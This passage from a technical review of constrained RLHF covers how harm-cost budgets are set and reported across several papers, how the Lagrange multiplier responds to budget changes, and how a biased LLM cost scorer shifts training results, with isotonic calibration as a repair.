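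Moskovitz and colleagues also tested the best version with limits 10% higher and 10% lower, and both changes lowered final quality. Few of the other papers test their chosen limits this directly.

The main disadvantage is the amount of training required. Finding the limits took ten training runs, before the run that produced the final model. If each of the eleven was a standard run of 128,000 steps, the total is about 1.4 million steps. The team also tried a shorter method that adjusts the limits during a single run of 256,000 steps. It uses the Nelder–Mead method, which keeps a small set of candidate pairs of limits and repeatedly replaces the worst one. To test each pair, the team trains the model to those limits and measures its quality there. The final quality was good, but the team warns that the range of workable limits was small, so some of the first guesses may already have been reasonable.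 In one run, the search settled on a pair that was better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

Both versions need a trustworthy measure of quality. To set a harm budget this way, developers could train a model to minimize the cost score and have people label its responses at intervals during training. They would set the budget at the score below which further reductions no longer reduce actual harm. Each round would need new labels, and the GPT-2 results, which relied on automatic measures, don't show how many labels would be enough.

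*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeats the method with a learned reward model, as a baseline for a different approach. It reports searching for the proxy point several times and keeping the most conservative result, which suggests the searches didn't all agree. A cautious limit avoids overshooting the proxy point, but it may also have weakened the baseline, since Moskovitz and colleagues found that limits 10% too low reduced final quality.

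### A target rate

Budgets are easiest to understand when each cost is either 0 or 1. If a violation costs 1 and anything else costs 0, the expected cost is the violation rate, so a budget of 0.01 allows a violation rate of at most 1%. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses such costs because they make the thresholds intuitive and put different behaviors on the same scale. The paper is mainly about how to combine costs with GRPO's advantages, and its experiments cover a grid game, driving and school mathematics, but not harmful text.

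In the driving experiments, a vision-language model plans a car's path. Girgis and colleagues limited the rates of causing a collision, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction to 1% each. They also considered a limit on traffic light violations, but left it out because the model almost never committed any in early tests.

They set the limits at 1% rather than zero to keep the training signal informative. The benchmark's own score drops to zero for a scene if the car breaks any of these rules. Training directly on that score lowered it from 0.651 to 0.612 on real scenes, while training with separate 1% limits raised it to 0.774. This supports treating the rules as limits on average rates, but the team didn't compare 1% with other rates.

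Another reason to avoid a budget of zero is that it violates Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a violation rate strictly below the budget. No policy can, because a violation rate can't be negative. The update rule would also raise the multiplier after every violation and never lower it.

Because the budget is a rate, readers can see immediately whether the model met it. The table shows violation rates on real scenes from a deliberately difficult test set.

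| Violation | Budget | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing a collision | 1% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Leaving the drivable area | 1% | 21.1% | 7.2% |
| Wrong direction | 1% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

The model met none of the budgets, though it came close on direction. On artificial scenes that test whether the car can recover from mistakes, the rates were 14.7%, 17.0% and 10.3%. The model may have done better on its training scenes, which were easier. A budget limits the average cost on the training prompts or scenes, and the rate can be far from the target on others.

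A model may also use its whole budget if violations help it earn reward. In the grid game, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low, with a 1% limit on each. During training, the violation rates rose toward the limit as the multipliers adjusted. Girgis and colleagues count this as a success because the agent used the violations it was allowed. A harm budget of 1% would likewise allow one harmful response in a hundred, even if the model could produce fewer.

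In the mathematics experiments, the model earns reward for short answers, while correctness and two formatting rules are constraints. Girgis and colleagues explain that the thresholds keep the model from giving up correctness to shorten its answers. The thresholds don't imply that correctness beyond them has no value. The main text doesn't give the thresholds.

In the driving and grid experiments, a simulator determines whether a violation occurred. A human or a model must judge whether text is harmful, so a 1% budget would limit the rate of harm the judge reports, which may differ from the true rate. Han's budgets of 0.10 for harm and refusals can also be read as rates, but they too depend on the scorer.

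### A cutoff for single responses

For its Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, with higher safety scores meaning safer responses. The safety score determined the reward if it was below 0.15, a threshold Meta justified statistically, or if Meta had marked the prompt as likely to provoke unsafe responses. Otherwise, the helpfulness score determined it.

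On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that the safety model scored below a cutoff of 0.15 were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), and the cutoff caught 55% of all the unsafe responses (a recall of 0.55). Developers can see the cutoff's effect from these figures, though they may disagree about whether it strikes the right balance.

The same method can't set a cost budget, because Meta's cutoff applies to each response separately, while a cost budget limits an average, in which a very safe response can offset a harmful one. Precision and recall depend only on which side of the cutoff each response falls, but an average also depends on how far away it is. Meta's method also has no multiplier to adjust. Dai and colleagues cite Llama 2 as an example of balancing helpfulness and safety by hand, which they wanted to replace with automatic adjustment toward a threshold.

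### What the papers report

To interpret a budget, readers need to know what the scores mean and what the model scored before and after training. To repeat the experiment, they also need the multiplier's settings. The table shows which of these details five papers report. The column for Girgis and colleagues describes the driving experiments unless otherwise noted.

| | Dai and colleagues | Chittepu and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Moskovitz and colleagues | Girgis and colleagues |
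|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0, −3, −3 | −4 (Llama), 0.8 (Qwen) | 1.495 | Two reward limits, shown in plots | 1% for each violation |
| Reason | Safety boundary for 0; none for −3 | Starting model's cost | Good trade-off among four values | Highest predicted quality | Near-perfect compliance |
| Source of scores | Cost model: comparisons and labels | Cost model: comparisons only | Safe RLHF's unified cost model | METEOR and intent classifier | Yes/no checks |
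| Starting model's cost | Plotted; no average | Called low for Llama; no number | No number | Plotted | 4.7%, 21.1%, 2.2% |
| Starting λ | 1, 0.5, 1 | Not needed | 2 | Not in main text | Not in main text |
| Step size | 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 | Not needed | 0.5 | Not in main text | Not in main text |
| Cap on λ | Not listed | Search limit not listed | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Averaging | Moving average; length not listed | 2,000 prompts, 20 responses each | 128 scores | Not in main text | One batch |
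| Final cost | No average; 2.45% harmful according to annotators | −4.13 for a budget of −4 | 3.05, on a different cost model | Plotted | 4.3%, 7.2%, 1.1% |
| Plot of λ over training | First round only | Not needed | Yes | Not in main text | Grid game |
| Repeated runs | None reported | None reported | None reported | 5 | 5 in the grid game |
| Budgets compared | None | 8 | 4 | 3 | None in main text |

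The starting and final costs matter most because, together with the budget, they show how far the cost had to fall and whether the model met the budget. Only Girgis and colleagues give both as numbers on the same scale as the budget. Du and colleagues train with one cost model and report results from another, so their final cost of 3.05 doesn't show whether the model met the budget of 1.495. Chittepu and colleagues also use a separate cost model to compare methods, but they report the cost on the original scale as well.

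How the multiplier changed during training is the next most useful thing to know, because it shows whether the budget, the cap or neither shaped the final model. Dai and colleagues plot λ only for the first round, when the budget was 0, so readers can't tell whether the model met the budget of −3 in the other two rounds, or whether −2 or −4 would have changed anything. Dai and colleagues write that by the third round the model was safe enough for training to maintain its harmlessness rather than increase it much. This suggests a small multiplier, but they give no value.

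Du and colleagues plot the multiplier. It rises while the cost is over budget and falls once the cost drops below budget, as it should. But the run starts from a model they had already trained with λ = 2 and lasts only 20 steps, too few to show whether the multiplier would settle.

Dai and colleagues' table of settings lists neither a cap on λ nor the length of the moving average, so anyone repeating the experiment has to look for them in the released code. Du and colleagues, who built on that code, report a cap of 10 and a window of 128 scores. At 16 responses per step, that window covers eight of the run's 20 steps, so the average still includes scores for responses from much earlier versions of the model.

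### Baselines with a different budget

Researchers who compare a new method with an older one often have to choose a budget for the older one too. Chittepu and colleagues retrained Safe RLHF with budgets of −4 and 0.8, because their cost models were different, and took the other settings from Dai and colleagues' paper. But the right starting multiplier, λ, also depends on the cost scale. If the new scores are twice as spread out, the old starting λ puts twice the intended weight on cost. Halving λ corrects this, and the old step size still works because Safe RLHF's update rule multiplies λ by the gap between cost and budget, so the halved λ and the doubled gap cancel. Dai and colleagues also list different starting multipliers and step sizes for different rounds, so "the settings from the paper" is ambiguous. Even so, Safe RLHF achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in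 the comparison for Llama. This result applies to Safe RLHF with these settings and provides little information about the original budgets.

Du and colleagues avoided this problem by downloading the model from Safe RLHF's third round, which was trained with its original budget of −3. It outperformed their own model on the Safe RLHF test set. This is a fair comparison of two finished models, but it doesn't separate the effects of the training methods from those of the budgets, because their own model was trained with a budget of 1.495 and a different cost model.

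Girgis and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison because they trained a PPO version with a multiplier under the same 1% limits, on the same scale, as their own method. A looser limit for one method therefore can't explain the differences in results. The PPO version had fewer collisions (1.4% compared with 4.3%) but left the drivable area more often (10.9% compared with 7.2%).

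## How much do results change when the budget changes?

Changing the budget can alter the trained model a great deal or not at all. A budget has no effect if it is above the average cost the model would reach with no cost penalty, and it is impossible to meet if it is below the lowest average cost the model can reach. Only budgets between these two costs control the result. For training with a KL penalty, theory also predicts how fast the multiplier has to rise as the budget tightens within that range.

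### The dual function

For each value of λ, some policy makes the Lagrangian as large as possible. The dual function g(λ) is that largest value. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, showed that the KL penalty gives it an explicit formula. Chittepu and colleagues write it for a single cost budget:

g(λ) = β · E_x[ log E_y[ exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) ] ] + λτ

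The outer average is over prompts x, and the inner one is over the starting model's responses y. The best multiplier is the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes g. Its slope is

g′(λ) = τ − C(λ)

where C(λ) is the expected cost of the best policy for that λ. If this policy is over budget, the slope is negative, so raising λ lowers g. The multiplier update in the training loop follows the same logic: it moves λ against an estimate of this slope. If the slope is already zero or positive at λ = 0, the minimum is there and the budget has no effect.

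The curvature of g is

g″(λ) = V(λ)/β

V is the variance of cost among the policy's responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts. It excludes differences in cost between prompts because changing the policy changes the responses but not the prompts. The variance appears because a small increase δ in λ multiplies each response's probability by exp(−δc/β), before rescaling. This moves probability from high-cost responses to low-cost ones, which lowers the average cost more when the costs are more spread out.

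The rate at which the multiplier changes with the budget follows in two steps. Since g″ is the derivative of τ − C(λ), expected cost changes with the multiplier at the rate C′(λ) = −V/β. When the budget binds, the best multiplier λ* satisfies C(λ*) = τ. Differentiating both sides with respect to τ gives C′(λ*) · dλ*/dτ = 1, so

dλ*/dτ = −β/V

Tightening the budget by a small amount raises the required multiplier by β/V times that amount. As the budget tightens, the policy concentrates on the lowest-cost responses to each prompt, V shrinks toward zero, and the multiplier grows without limit. The multiplier λ is the loss in the rest of the objective per unit of cost removed, so each further cut in cost also lowers the rest of the objective more than the last one did.

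The two-response example, with rewards of 4 and 2 and costs of +2 and −2, shows how steep this gets. Suppose the starting model gives full and partial help equally often and β = 1. With no penalty, training produces full help 88% of the time, at an average cost of 1.52, so any budget above 1.52 does nothing. Tighter budgets give these values:

| Budget τ | Share of full help | Variance V | Required λ | Rise in λ per unit of tightening (β/V) |
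|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 25% | 3.00 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| −1.5 | 12.5% | 1.75 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| −1.9 | 2.5% | 0.39 | 1.42 | 2.6 |
| −1.99 | 0.25% | 0.04 | 2.00 | 25 |

Lowering the budget from 0 to −1 raises the multiplier λ by 0.27. Near −2, the lowest possible cost, lowering the budget by just 0.09 raises λ by 0.58.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, prove two related results for a floor on a second reward, restated here for a cost budget. The first is that g has positive curvature over any bounded range of λ as long as cost varies among the responses to at least some prompts, so a binding budget has exactly one correct multiplier. The second is an upper limit on that multiplier. If a policy's expected cost is below the budget by some margin ρ, then λ* is at most the objective lost by switching from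 the best unconstrained policy to this one, divided by ρ. For a budget of −1.5 in the example, always giving partial help has a margin of 0.5 and puts the limit at 4.3, well above the actual 0.99. As the budget approaches the lowest possible cost, every margin shrinks to zero and the limit grows without bound.

### A sweep with best-of-20 selection

Chittepu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-3B at eight budgets show the same pattern. These results come from best-of-20 selection, not from training the model's weights. The last column below is the rise in λ from the row above divided by the fall in measured cost.

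| Budget | Multiplier | Measured cost | Rise in λ per point of cost removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.503 | – |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 | – |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 | 0.48 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 | 0.81 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 | 1.4 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 | 4.3 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 | 110 |
| −5.00 | Infeasible | – | – |

Budgets of −2 and −3 are looser than the unpenalized cost, so they change nothing. From −3.50 to −4.25, the measured cost follows the budget closely, and each step takes a larger increase in λ. The step from −4.25 to −4.50 raises λ more than tenfold and lowers the measured cost by only 0.14. At λ = 17.4, the system gives up 17 points of reward to avoid one point of cost, so it picks the least harmful of the 20 responses nearly every time.

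In theory, the last column should be roughly β/V, which would mean that V fell by a factor of about 200 across the sweep. That figure is only a rough guide because best-of-20 selection doesn't draw responses from the exact distribution in the formula, and Chittepu and colleagues don't give their value of β.

The selection method also determines the lowest feasible budget. A budget of −5 is infeasible here because even the lowest-cost sampled responses average above −5. Training the weights can make a model frequently give responses that it almost never gave before, so a trained model might reach −5.

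At the other end of the range, the multiplier for a budget of −3.50 is 0.066 rather than zero, even though the unpenalized cost of −3.503 already meets that budget. The team deliberately chose high values of λ, which probably explains both this result and the gap of about 0.13 between most of the budgets and the measured cost. At −4.50 the gap is only 0.02, because extra λ has almost no effect there.

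### Sweeps with trained weights

Huang and colleagues tested whether trained models follow the theory. They set eight budgets as required safety gains over the starting model, a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. The requirements ranged from −1.4 points, which allows the model to become somewhat less safe, to 5.4 points. For each one, they calculated λ from the starting model's responses and then trained a model with that λ. They measured safety with the first Beaver cost model that Dai and colleagues released. The trained models' gains were close to the predictions and nearly met the requirements. This is good evidence that the dual function describes weight training as well as selection. The experiment doesn't test the usual training loop, because λ stayed fixed during each run.

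Han varied the budget in runs where the multiplier updated during training. The runs lasted 80 steps and used Jev, a scorer that returns probabilities for yes-or-no questions. Han measured harm on 1,037 adversarial prompts that were not in the training data, using a separate language model as the judge.

| Harm budget | Jev's harm estimate, end of training | λ, end of training | Held-out harm | Over-refusal |
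|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0 | 12.2% | 4% |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 12.0% | 2% |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.42 | 7.6% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 3.78 | 6.5% | 3% |

The loosest budget, 0.20, had no detectable effect on held-out harm. Compared with the run without a budget, it removed 29 harmful responses and added 27. Tightening the budget to 0.10 lowered harm by 4.4 points, and tightening it to 0.05 lowered harm by another 1.1. However, the 0.05 run had not reached its budget after 80 steps. Its harm estimate was still 0.09, and its multiplier was still rising. The three budgets ranked in the same order on each of the four benchmarks that supplied the test prompts.

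That sweep used one random seed. Han repeated the 0.10 budget and the run without a budget with two more, and the results varied widely:

| Run | Harm without a budget | Harm with a budget of 0.10 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed used in the sweep | 12.2% | 7.6% | 4.6 points |
| Second seed | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.7 points |
| Third seed | 10.0% | 9.8% | 0.2 points |

Final harm ranged from 5.1% to 9.8% across runs with the same budget. This spread of 4.7 points is larger than the difference in harm between any two neighboring budgets in the sweep. The budget seems to lower harm, by 3.5 points on average, but one seed isn't enough to show how much a budget of 0.05 improves on 0.10.

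Han found a possible reason for the variation. The run with the smallest reduction also had the lowest harm estimate early in training (0.20, compared with 0.26 and 0.36), so its multiplier rose least, averaging 1.33 compared with 1.60 and 2.36. Three runs can't establish this, but it fits how the multiplier is updated. In a short run, the result depends on both the budget and how much penalty builds up during training.

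Du and colleagues compared budgets that are much closer together. They enforced these budgets during training with Dai and colleagues' unified cost model. The scores below come from the older Beaver v1.0 reward and cost models, applied to responses to the Safe RLHF test set. Harmlessness is the cost score with its sign reversed, so higher is better in both columns.

| Budget | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
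|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

Looser budgets produced models that were both more helpful and more harmful, as expected. Four results would fall into the predicted order by chance only one time in 24, so the budget probably had some effect. But the changes were larger than the theory predicts. When a budget binds, expected cost should change by as much as the budget does. Here a change of 0.2 in the budget moved the cost by 8.1 points. The two cost models have different scales, but the scales would have to differ by a factor of about 40 to explain this.

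The changes are also uneven. Helpfulness rose by 5.7 points between budgets of 1.495 and 1.5, and by 5.9 points between 1.5 and 1.6, although the second budget increase was 20 times as large. The budget can explain little of the first rise. Under Dai and colleagues' update rule, with Du and colleagues' step size of 0.5 and λ near its starting value of 2, a budget difference of 0.005 changes λ by about 0.01 per update, or roughly 0.2 over the 20 training steps. Random variation between runs is a more likely cause, so the table is weak evidence that results are this sensitive to the budget.

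### The judge affects the answer

All of these results depend on who or what scores the responses. Chittepu and colleagues evaluated best-of-20 selection for Llama with the multiplier λ set to 0, the calibrated value of 0.6, and a deliberately excessive 2.0. They scored responses to 1,024 test prompts with the unified Beaver reward and cost models and with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that rated helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. The Beaver models rated the responses at λ = 0 as very harmful, and by their scores, raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 lowered helpfulness with little further gain in harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same ratings at all three multipliers.

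Chittepu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o-mini not separating helpfulness from harmlessness. Across all the methods and multipliers they tested, its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, while the Beaver scores had a correlation of 0.13. If a judge's ratings mix the two qualities, a gain in harmlessness and a loss of helpfulness can cancel out. They conclude that the Beaver models measure the trade-off better.

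Their other results weaken this explanation. For three methods that steer the model token by token as it writes, the same judge's harmlessness ratings improved as λ rose, so mixing the two qualities didn't make the judge insensitive to λ in general. The correlation of 0.73 is also hard to interpret because it pools different methods. If some methods produce better responses in every respect, even a judge that separates the two qualities perfectly will give correlated ratings.

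The change may have been too small for GPT-4o-mini to detect. Raising λ from 0 to 0.6 lowers the average cost by about 0.63. When two responses differ by that much, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators will rank the higher-cost one as more harmful only 65% of the time. Ratings from 1 to 10 could easily fail to reflect such a difference.

The Beaver models may also overstate the effect. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on BeaverTails, and Dai and colleagues used the same harm categories for the Beaver models' training data. The cost model and the Beaver models may therefore share some errors, and a response that one wrongly scores as safe is likely to get a good score from the other. Human ratings of the responses at λ = 0 and λ = 0.6 would help settle the question, but Chittepu and colleagues report none.

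Other teams' results suggest that the design of the evaluation matters too. Du and colleagues also found that GPT-4's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness rose together. They suggest this happened because all the test questions were sensitive, even those used to judge helpfulness, and because GPT-4 tends to rate safer models as more helpful. Huang and colleagues used separate prompts for helpfulness and safety, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each response with one from the starting model. They found that a larger λ increased safety and reduced helpfulness. Separate prompts may have made this trade-off visible, but the study also used a different judge, direct comparisons instead of ratings, and trained models instead of best-of-20 selection.

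Harm fell as the budget tightened in all three of Han's measurements, but the measured rates differed. For budgets of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the main judge, which was given only text, found harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. A second judge that was also given the images found 19.7%, 15.0% and 13.7%. Han also had one person label 200 responses and used the labels to estimate rates for every model, which came to 12.9%, 9.1% and 8.2%. Going from the loosest budget to the tightest lowered harm by similar amounts in the three measurements (5.5, 6.0 and 4.7 points). However, the model trained with a budget of 0.10 had a harm rate below 10% according to the text judge and the human labels, but 15.0% according to the judge that was given the images.

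### Slack, binding and infeasible budgets in a training log

A budget is slack if the model would meet it without any penalty, binding if the penalty holds the cost at the budget, and infeasible if no penalty can bring the cost down to the budget. Developers can usually tell these cases apart by plotting the average cost and the multiplier over training.

| Regime | Average cost | Multiplier | Effect of a slightly different budget |
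|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Settles below the budget | Falls to zero | Little or none |
| Binding | Settles around the budget | Settles above zero | Cost moves with the budget |
| Infeasible | Settles above the budget | Climbs to its cap and stays there | Little or none, because the cap sets the penalty |

These patterns describe the cost that the scorer reports, which may differ from the true rate of harm.

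A slack budget can look active early in training. In Han's run with a budget of 0.20, the multiplier rose to 0.98 while the model was over budget. It then fell, and stayed at zero from step 53. Slack budgets are harder to recognize under Dai and colleagues' logarithmic update rule, because the multiplier falls more and more slowly and never reaches zero. Under that rule, a small, shrinking multiplier and a cost well below the budget indicate a slack budget.

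A rising multiplier is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the budget is infeasible or that training hasn't finished. With the basic update rule, a constant gap between cost and budget raises λ linearly. At the end of Han's run with a budget of 0.05, the gap was about 0.04 and α was 0.5, so λ was rising by about 0.02 per step. At that rate, λ would have taken about 300 more steps to rise from 3.78 to its cap of 10, so it couldn't have reached the cap within the 80 steps logged, even if the budget had been infeasible. The average cost is more informative. If it is still falling, the budget may be feasible, and if it has stayed flat while λ kept rising, the budget is probably infeasible. Han extended the run to 120 steps and the multiplier settled, so the budget was feasible.

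The cap can also make a feasible budget look infeasible. In the best-of-20 sweep, a budget of −4.50 was feasible but needed a multiplier of 17.4. With a cap of 10, a common choice, the multiplier would have stayed at 10 and the cost slightly above the budget. Raising the cap would fix this but achieve little, since increasing λ from 1.7 to 17.4 lowered the cost by only 0.14.

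## What happens when the cost score is biased?

Whether a budget is slack, binding or infeasible depends on the scorer's average cost. If that average is wrong, the multiplier is affected by the error as well as by the model's behavior. Han shows that the error can determine whether the multiplier settles, climbs to its cap or falls to zero, even when the scorer ranks responses well by harm.

### Ranking and level

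The policy update compares the cost scores of responses to the same prompt, so the scores must rank those responses correctly. The multiplier update compares the average of the same scores with the budget, so they must also be at the right level.

Suppose a model writes four responses to a prompt and only the first is harmful. One scorer gives them 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.95, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20. Both rank the harmful response highest, but the first scorer's average is 0.25, the true rate of harm, and the second's is 0.50. With a budget of 0.30, the multiplier falls with the first scorer and rises with the second.

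Researchers usually evaluate scorers by how well they rank responses. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. Its AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers was 0.71, well above chance. But when they converted its scores to probabilities with a sigmoid, the average predicted chance of being correct was 90%, while only 47% of the answers were correct.

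Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem earlier with simulated robots. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, they used a critic network to predict future cost, and they call its bias "doubly important" when the critic both guides the policy and sets the multiplier. In their experiments, this bias prevented agents from learning safe behavior, so they updated the multiplier with the costs recorded in each episode instead. Language model training can't use this fix because it has no such record of costs.

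### Where a biased multiplier comes to rest

Let h be the true rate of harm and ĥ the scorer's average on the same responses. The mean bias, b = ĥ − h, is positive when the scorer overstates harm. Each update changes λ by α(ĥ − τ), within the limits set for λ.

If the policy and the multiplier λ have both stopped changing and there is no sampling noise, Han's result relates the true rate to the bias in each of the three places where λ can settle.

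- If λ is between zero and the cap, the update leaves it unchanged only when ĥ = τ. Since ĥ = h + b, the true rate is h = τ − b. With a budget of 0.10 and a bias of +0.04, the model settles at a true harm rate of 6%. With a bias of −0.04, it settles at 14%.
- If λ is zero and stays there, then ĥ ≤ τ, so h ≤ τ − b. With a bias of −0.15, a model that does harm 20% of the time has a reported rate of 5%. It appears to meet the budget of 0.10, so the budget has no effect.
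- If λ is at the cap and stays there, then ĥ ≥ τ, so h ≥ τ − b. With a bias of +0.16, meeting the budget would take a true rate of −6%. Even a harmless model would have a reported rate of 16%, so λ climbs to the cap.

This proof makes no assumption about how well the scorer ranks responses. It also does not show how long λ takes to settle, which matters because Han's main runs last only 80 steps.

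### A refusal score that was too high

Han used Qwen3-VL-2B as the vision-language model and set the harm and refusal budgets to 0.10 each. Han chose 120 harmful training prompts that the starting model helped with only some of the time, because GRPO provides no training signal when a group of responses all score the same.

Han used an unmodified copy of Qwen3.5-4B, an openly available language model, as the scorer. It receives a question about a response, such as whether the response declines the request, and a numbered list of answers. Its probabilities for the answer numbers determine the score, a method from Li and Wagle's *LLM-as-Jev* (2026). For a harmful prompt, the base reward is one minus the harm score. For a legitimate prompt, the base reward combines a usefulness score with one minus the refusal score. The budgets then add penalties to the base reward.

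This scorer ranked harmful responses well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but it greatly overestimated the refusal rate. On legitimate training prompts, it gave an average refusal rate of 0.18, while a separate judge model, Qwen3.8-Max, labeled only 2% of the responses as refusals. The bias was therefore +0.16, and no model could meet the budget.

The fixed-point result predicts that the refusal multiplier will rise to its cap. The reported rate was 0.08 over budget, so with α = 0.5 the multiplier should gain 0.04 per step, or 3.2 over 80 steps. It reached 2.8 in Han's first run. At that pace it would have needed well over 200 steps to reach its cap of 10, so the run ended before it got there.

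The mistake in one budget also weakened the other. A large refusal multiplier penalizes anything that looks like a refusal on legitimate prompts, and Han argues that this made the model less likely to refuse harmful prompts too. The table gives averages over three random seeds. Han measured harm on 1,037 adversarial prompts and refusals on 100 legitimate ones, with Qwen3.8-Max as the judge. Han computed advantages using the method of Girgis and colleagues, which standardizes the reward and each cost separately before weighting them.

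| Training | Harm | Refusals of legitimate requests | Final harm multiplier | Final refusal multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 8.9% | 1.3% | – | – |
| Budgets with raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10 | 2.42 |
| Budgets with calibrated scores | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92 | 0.00 |

Calibration gave the lowest harm rate with every seed. Compared with the runs without a budget, it removed 168 harmful responses and added 40. The improvement was larger on HADES, a benchmark of harmful requests hidden in images, which Han did not use for training or calibration. The harm rate there was 28.9% without a budget, 23.6% with raw scores and 12.8% with calibrated scores.

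Refusals of legitimate requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0%. Han reports in the summary that over-refusal was at most 2%, but that figure covers 400 prompts, including 300 from a second benchmark on which the models hardly ever refused. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests lowered harm to 5.0% but made it refuse 25% of the 100 legitimate prompts. The calibrated budgets achieved about the same harm rate with far fewer refusals of legitimate prompts.

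The final harm multipliers were nearly equal with raw and calibrated scores, so a heavier weight on harm doesn't explain the improvement. Han separated the causes in runs that left advantages unscaled. In one seed, harm was 12.7% with raw scores, 8.1% after calibrating only the refusal score, 8.7% after calibrating only the harm score and 7.1% after calibrating both. Differences of about a point could be chance. Over three seeds, harm was 6.1% with both scores calibrated and 9.1% with the refusal budget dropped, and calibration gave lower harm in every seed, so removing the false pressure against refusing was only part of the benefit.

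The experiment supports the predicted direction of the multipliers more strongly than it supports the formula h = τ − b. In the calibrated run for which Han labeled every training response, 3.2% of responses were harmful over the last 20 steps. The calibrated estimate was within 0.03 of that, well below the budget of 0.10. The harm multiplier must therefore still have been falling, by about 0.02 or more per step. In a longer run, it would have kept falling until it reached zero or harm rose back to 10%. The low harm rates after 80 steps may be partly due to a harm penalty that had not finished falling.

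### Changing the level but not the ranking

Comparing raw and calibrated scores doesn't fully isolate the effect of the scores' level. Han therefore trained models with Jev's probabilities raised to a power, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Only the penalties and the multiplier update used the altered scores.

| Harm score used | Average on labeled training responses | Final multipliers (harm, refusal), one seed | Harm on test prompts, three seeds |
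|---|---|---|---|
| p^0.3 | 0.46 | 10, 10 | 7.1% |
| p | 0.16 | 1.42, 0.45 | 7.5% |
| p³ | 0.05 | 0, 0 | 12.2% |

Raising the score to the power 0.3 turns 0.01 into 0.25, so even a nearly harmless response exceeds the budget. If every response had the same score, that score would have to be below about 0.0005 to meet the budget. Both multipliers climbed to the cap in all three seeds. With a power of 3, a score of 0.46 becomes 0.10, so a model could meet the budget even if the scorer rated every response almost as likely to be harmful as not. In all three seeds, both multipliers ended at zero and harm was no lower than without a budget.

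The saturated runs did not do more harm than the runs with the original scores. This doesn't show that saturation is safe, because another cap could have produced a different model.

Raising the scores to a power also changes the penalties. With a power of 0.3, the gap between scores of 0.5 and 0.9 shrinks from 0.40 to 0.16, so a multiplier of 10 has less effect on that comparison than its size suggests. Changing the score only in the multiplier update would have fully isolated the effect of the score's level. Still, the original, inflated and deflated scores rank responses identically, and the multipliers matched the fixed-point prediction.

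### How the repair works

Han's repair takes an extra training run and a few hundred labels.

1. Train once without a budget and save responses from the whole run.
2. Have a judge label a few hundred of them, marking harm on harmful prompts and refusal on legitimate ones.
3. For each question, use isotonic regression to fit a map from the scorer's probability to the frequency of the label.
4. Train again with the mapped scores in the penalties and the multiplier update, and the raw scores in the base reward.

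As an example of the third step, suppose six responses have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, and the judge labels them 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means harmful. The label drops from 1 to 0 between the third and fourth responses, but the map can't decrease as the score rises, so the method replaces those two labels with their average. The mapped scores are then 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. These average 0.5, the true share of harmful responses, while the raw scores average only 0.36.

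Averaging labels within a block doesn't change their total, so the mapped scores have the same mean as the labels on the data used to fit the mapping. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses this property to estimate chatbot quality from cheap automatic scores and a small number of expensive labels.

The map can't improve a poor ranking. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) compared 17 ways of calibrating a language model judge. Fourteen significantly reduced its error, but the median rank correlation with human judgments was 0.494 both before and after calibration. Isotonic regression can also create ties. In the example, it maps the scores of 0.60 and 0.90 to 1, so a reward based on the mapped scores wouldn't distinguish between those two responses. Han keeps the raw scores in the base reward for this reason.

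Han also tried using the map in the base reward. With Jev as the scorer, harm was 7.0%, compared with 5.7% with a raw base reward. A second comparison used the open scorer and Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two parameters. Harm was 8.7% with the curve applied everywhere and 7.6% with raw scores in the base reward. A smooth rising curve creates no ties between scores, so lost distinctions can't explain the second result. Each comparison used one seed, and the evidence for keeping the base reward raw is weaker than the evidence for correcting the level.

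The isotonic map also overestimated cost in the Jev experiment. On labeled responses that Han had kept out of the fit, the average mapped score was 0.25, while the judge's rate was 0.21. If that bias of +0.04 persisted, a budget of 0.10 would have corresponded to a true rate of 6%. Harm over three seeds was 5.8% with the map and 7.5% without it, but some of this reduction may have come from the budget being tighter than intended.

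### When the bias moves

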